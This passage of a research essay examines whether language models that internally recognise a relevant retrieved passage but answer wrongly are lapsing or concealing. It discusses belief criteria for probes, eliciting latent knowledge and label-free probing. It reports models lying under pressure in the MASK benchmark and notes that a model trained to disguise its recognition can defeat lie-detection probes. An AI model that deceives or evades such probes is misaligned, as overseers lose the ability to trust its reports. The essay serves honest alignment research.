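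For the largest model, the prompt alone did almost as well as the best training method, but it made little difference to the two smaller models. Rewarding the model for finding the evidence helped both Qwen models a little more than rewarding right answers alone, but not the DeepSeek model. Training a model to quote before it answers is therefore promising, but not reliably better than rewarding only right answers.

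Fine-tuning made all three models worse, which *Lost in the Noise* attributes to the models losing existing abilities. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a case where training helped. Irrelevant documents cut a base model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 per cent, and training on questions with irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10 per cent. None of the documents in that test contained the answer, so a model could do well by ignoring them all, which would not help when one of them is relevant.

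Longer reasoning does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Lost in the Noise*, models wrote more and scored lower as the distracting text became more similar to the question. The similar text may have caused both changes by making the questions harder, but the extra reasoning did not make up for the added difficulty.

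## Is the gap a form of dishonesty, and what does it teach about eliciting latent knowledge?

Suppose the prompt contains the passage naming Fowler and Baker as the designers of the Forth Bridge, and a probe on the model's hidden states picks it out, but the model still tells the user that Thomas Bouch designed the bridge. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell", which makes it sound like a lie. Whether it is a lie depends mostly on whether the model believes anything that contradicts its answer.

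### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

Truthfulness here means saying what is true, and honesty means saying what one believes. A person can do one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) recounts a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, so he is lying, even though the comrade happens to be there and his statement is true.

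On the traditional definition in that article, a person lies if they make a statement to someone else that they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The Bouch answer is a statement addressed to a user, so whether it is a lie depends on the model's belief and intention. An intention to deceive is hard to argue for, because nothing in an ordinary RAG prompt gives the model a reason to mislead anyone about bridges. But *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers reject that condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also leave out intention and count a model as dishonest if its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it.

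Even on these broader definitions, the model must believe or know something incompatible with "Thomas Bouch". A relevance signal may not be enough, because marking a passage as useful is different from representing that Fowler and Baker designed the bridge. A model that registered the passage as relevant but misread the names would have made a mistake and have no contrary belief to hide.

### Is the relevance signal a belief?

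One approach is to define belief by behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. By that standard, a model believes that Bouch designed the bridge if it names him in reply to a neutral question and still does so when the question is reworded. Its answer is then inaccurate but honest. If its answers vary, it has no belief on the matter. The definition doesn't refer to hidden states, so a probe's results could not change these classifications.

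Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They point out that economists can elicit people's beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive payment and might not care about it. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that what a probe decodes should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Relevance probes do reasonably well. But accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe may be detecting another property that coincides with the intended one in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, using data without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on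 common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. Word overlap between question and passage could mislead a relevance probe in the same way.

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent and stay the same when a question is reworded. If the Fowler and Baker passage counts as relevant to "Who designed the Forth Bridge?", it should also count as relevant to "Which engineers were responsible for the Forth Bridge?" Bernardelle and colleagues' probes worked across languages, which suggests that they are somewhat independent of wording. A direct test would compare the probe's classifications across many rewordings of the same question.

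Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons, since a representation that must be found again for every topic is of little help to anyone who wants to know what the model believes. Luo and colleagues' answerability direction meets this requirement fairly well, as it lost only a few points on unfamiliar question sets.

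The disputed criterion is use, which requires that the model tend to use the representation as one uses a belief when it determines its output. Because this criterion concerns a tendency, a recognition–use gap, where the answer does not reflect the signal, does not by definition rule out belief. People sometimes fail to act on what they believe, and a signal that governed most answers could still count as a belief when it failed to govern one.

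It is hard to test whether a model uses a representation, because the same belief can produce opposite behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive. They suggest altering the representation and looking for the corresponding mistake. If someone shifts the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, the model was probably using it. The equivalent test here would be to shift the representation of the Fowler and Baker passage towards "irrelevant" and see whether the model switches its answer to Bouch.

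Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, added a "recognition" direction to the hidden states of a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. This made the model choose that option more often than adding random directions did, though still only a minority of the time. This is evidence that models use an internal signal of which answer is right, but it doesn't show that they use a signal of which passage is relevant.

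### A lapse or a concealment?

If the relevance signal does count as a belief, the wrong answer could be a lapse of competence, in which the information exists inside the model but fails to reach the output. *Structured but Silent* (2026) takes this view of such gaps in general, and describes generation as a channel that loses information. The wrong answer could also be a failure of honesty, in which the model expresses something other than what it believes because its training or prompt favours a different answer.

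Villuri and colleagues first suspected that training on human preferences could make a model's answers diverge from its hidden states, because it rewards confident, agreeable answers and does not directly supervise those states. Their results suggest otherwise. The small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every logic question had nearly the same bias before any preference training, when it was still a plain text predictor. The 8-billion-parameter version also had a more mundane failure, with 113 of 1,200 replies containing neither "YES" nor "NO".

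One way to separate the two explanations is to vary the incentive to give a false answer. Ren and colleagues did this for 30 models, using about 1,500 examples. Each example pairs a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, with neutral questions that establish what the model believes. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the result shows why an accuracy test can't replace an honesty test.

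One of the benchmark's categories is close to RAG. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, the prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The facts are in the prompt, so there is no need to ask what the model believes. With retrieved passages, the model's belief would have to be checked separately, because it can overlook or misread a fact among near misses.

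A version for the Forth Bridge could keep the question and passages fixed and add an instruction to promote an exhibition about Bouch. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the gap is a lapse | If the gap is concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reason to name Bouch | Little change in errors | More errors |
| Remove every such reason | Errors remain | Errors mostly disappear |
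| Add closer near misses | More errors | Little change in errors |

The evidence on ordinary RAG fits the middle column much better. Errors appear with neutral prompts, and they increase when the near misses are harder or the prompt is longer. None of these conditions gives the model a motive to deceive. A pressured model could fail in both ways, though, and the added near misses might also give it a convenient false answer.

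Asking the model directly which passage answers the question is less decisive. A model that identifies the right passage and then names Bouch might be concealing something, or it might have failed to connect the two steps, like the models that note a contradiction and then ignore it. The direct question is more useful when asked both with and without an incentive to promote Bouch. If the model identifies the passage and answers correctly without the incentive, but does neither with it, a lapse is an unlikely explanation.

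A probe alone can't settle the question either. Dingeto found that internal recognition of the right answer stayed high when models were instructed or trained to hide it, and fell when researchers had removed the knowledge. The method can therefore help to distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that lacks the knowledge. But recognition would also be high in a model that tried to answer and failed to use the knowledge it had. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

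### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers care about this partly because future systems may know things that their users can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast correctly what the camera will show, the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, and the problem is how to get the model to report it.

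The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers in easy cases, where they understand everything that happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model represents into human terms, so it reports a theft even when the camera shows a diamond.
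- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so easy cases can't show which one training has produced. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change with the prediction model's internal state, since the simulator uses only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without revealing what that state represents.

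*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training that uses feedback and depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because an honest system and one that simulates the evaluators can earn the same reward. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely such training is to produce a system that isn't honest, and it leaves room for methods that examine a model's internals.

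Probes are one such method, but a relevance probe trained on human labels has a version of the same problem. It could learn whether a passage supports the answer, or whether an assessor would mark the passage as relevant. The two agree on every correctly labelled example but would differ on a wrong passage that persuades most readers, which is where an independent signal would be most valuable.

### Finding knowledge without labels

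If the labels cause the ambiguity, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". They adjust the hidden states to remove the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and "No", then train a linear probe $p$ to minimise

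$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. No human labels the answers as right or wrong. The probe can still give high scores to false answers and low scores to true ones, so the researchers reported whichever orientation was more accurate.

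Averaged over five models and ten question sets, the label-free probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 per cent of the time after an adjustment to balance the two answers, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't explain why they did worse than the label-free probe. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't work on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the label-free probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

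Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can minimise the training objective without detecting knowledge. If $h(q)$ is any yes-or-no feature of a question, equal to 0 or 1, a probe can set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. A probe that detected whether the question had an even number of words would therefore get a perfect score.

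This might not matter if training always found knowledge in practice. To check, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then applied label-free methods to the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs the probe instead separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgements everyone copies and included her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

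Like Alice, a near miss in a RAG prompt presents the model with a confident claim, so a label-free probe could track what the passage asserts or which passage stands out most. Removing the human labels avoids one source of ambiguity but does not ensure that the most prominent feature is the one people want.

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a definition that makes internal and external knowledge directly comparable. For a question $q$, they form every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. If $\Omega$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is any method of scoring answers with the model, then

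$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega}$$

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its internal computations gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

They tested this on about 1,700 questions without passages, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it never came up. The internal score came from a linear probe. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40 per cent higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B,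 48 per cent for Mistral-7B and only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. It was 12.5 per cent in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Among the output scores, asking the model whether an answer was correct always did best. On the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine, Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct ranked 5 correctly, and the probe ranked all 8.

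We can apply the same measure to passages. The scores below are invented. The output score might be the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether the passage answers the question "Who designed the Forth Bridge?"

| Passage | Hidden-state score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler and Baker's design of the Forth Bridge (relevant) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bouch's design of the first Tay Bridge | 0.6 | 0.8 |
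| The design of the Forth Road Bridge | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The painting of the Forth Bridge | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The design of Tower Bridge | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pairing the relevant passage with each of the four distracting ones gives four pairs. The hidden state ranks all four correctly ($K = 1$) and the output ranks two correctly ($K = 0.5$), so the relative gap is 100 per cent. The Tay Bridge passage has the highest output score, which would fit the answer "Thomas Bouch".

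This comparison has an advantage over the agreement scores used for relevance judgements, because a model that said "relevant" too often would show no gap. But the probe would still be trained on labels and the output score would not, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. A single prompt would prove little, and a gap against one output score would not meet their definition of hidden knowledge, which requires the internal score to beat every output score. A gap would also mean something different here, because their study concerns facts stored in the model's parameters, whereas here the answer is in the prompt and the only hidden information is which passage contains it.

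Work from late 2026 suggests that the gap is often small when measured against strong baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used output information. This raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on another task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states were at most about 3 points better than prompt features at predicting whether an answer would be correct.

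### Is passage relevance a good test case?

The main argument in favour is that people can check the answers. Anyone can read the Fowler and Baker passage and see that it names the designers, so they can disprove a false claim to have elicited what the model recognised. The prompt also contains both the question and the passage, so the model has everything it needs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

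Checkable labels also let researchers simulate the harder problem. They could train a probe on labels from people who had seen only a short preview of each document, then test it on documents whose full text contradicts the preview. A direct translator's answers would match the full text, while a human simulator's would match the judgement of someone who had read only the preview. Careful readers of the whole document could check which was right. The result would show, at least in this setting, whether a probe trained on limited human judgement can be more accurate than that judgement.

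The case against using this gap to study how to elicit latent knowledge is that it leaves out the main difficulty. Friedl and colleagues define latent facts as those hidden from the person asking, but anyone who can read a short passage can judge whether it is relevant. A method could succeed by imitating competent assessors, which would be little evidence that it works on questions no assessor can answer. Ordinary RAG errors also seem to be lapses, so a method that corrects them might fail on a model with a reason to conceal what it has found.

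The first objection is weaker for some documents. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret them, so the shapes of nearby objects remain latent. A million-token prompt of technical records could put a reader in much the same position. Relevance would then be a real case of latent knowledge, but the labels that made it a convenient test would no longer be available.
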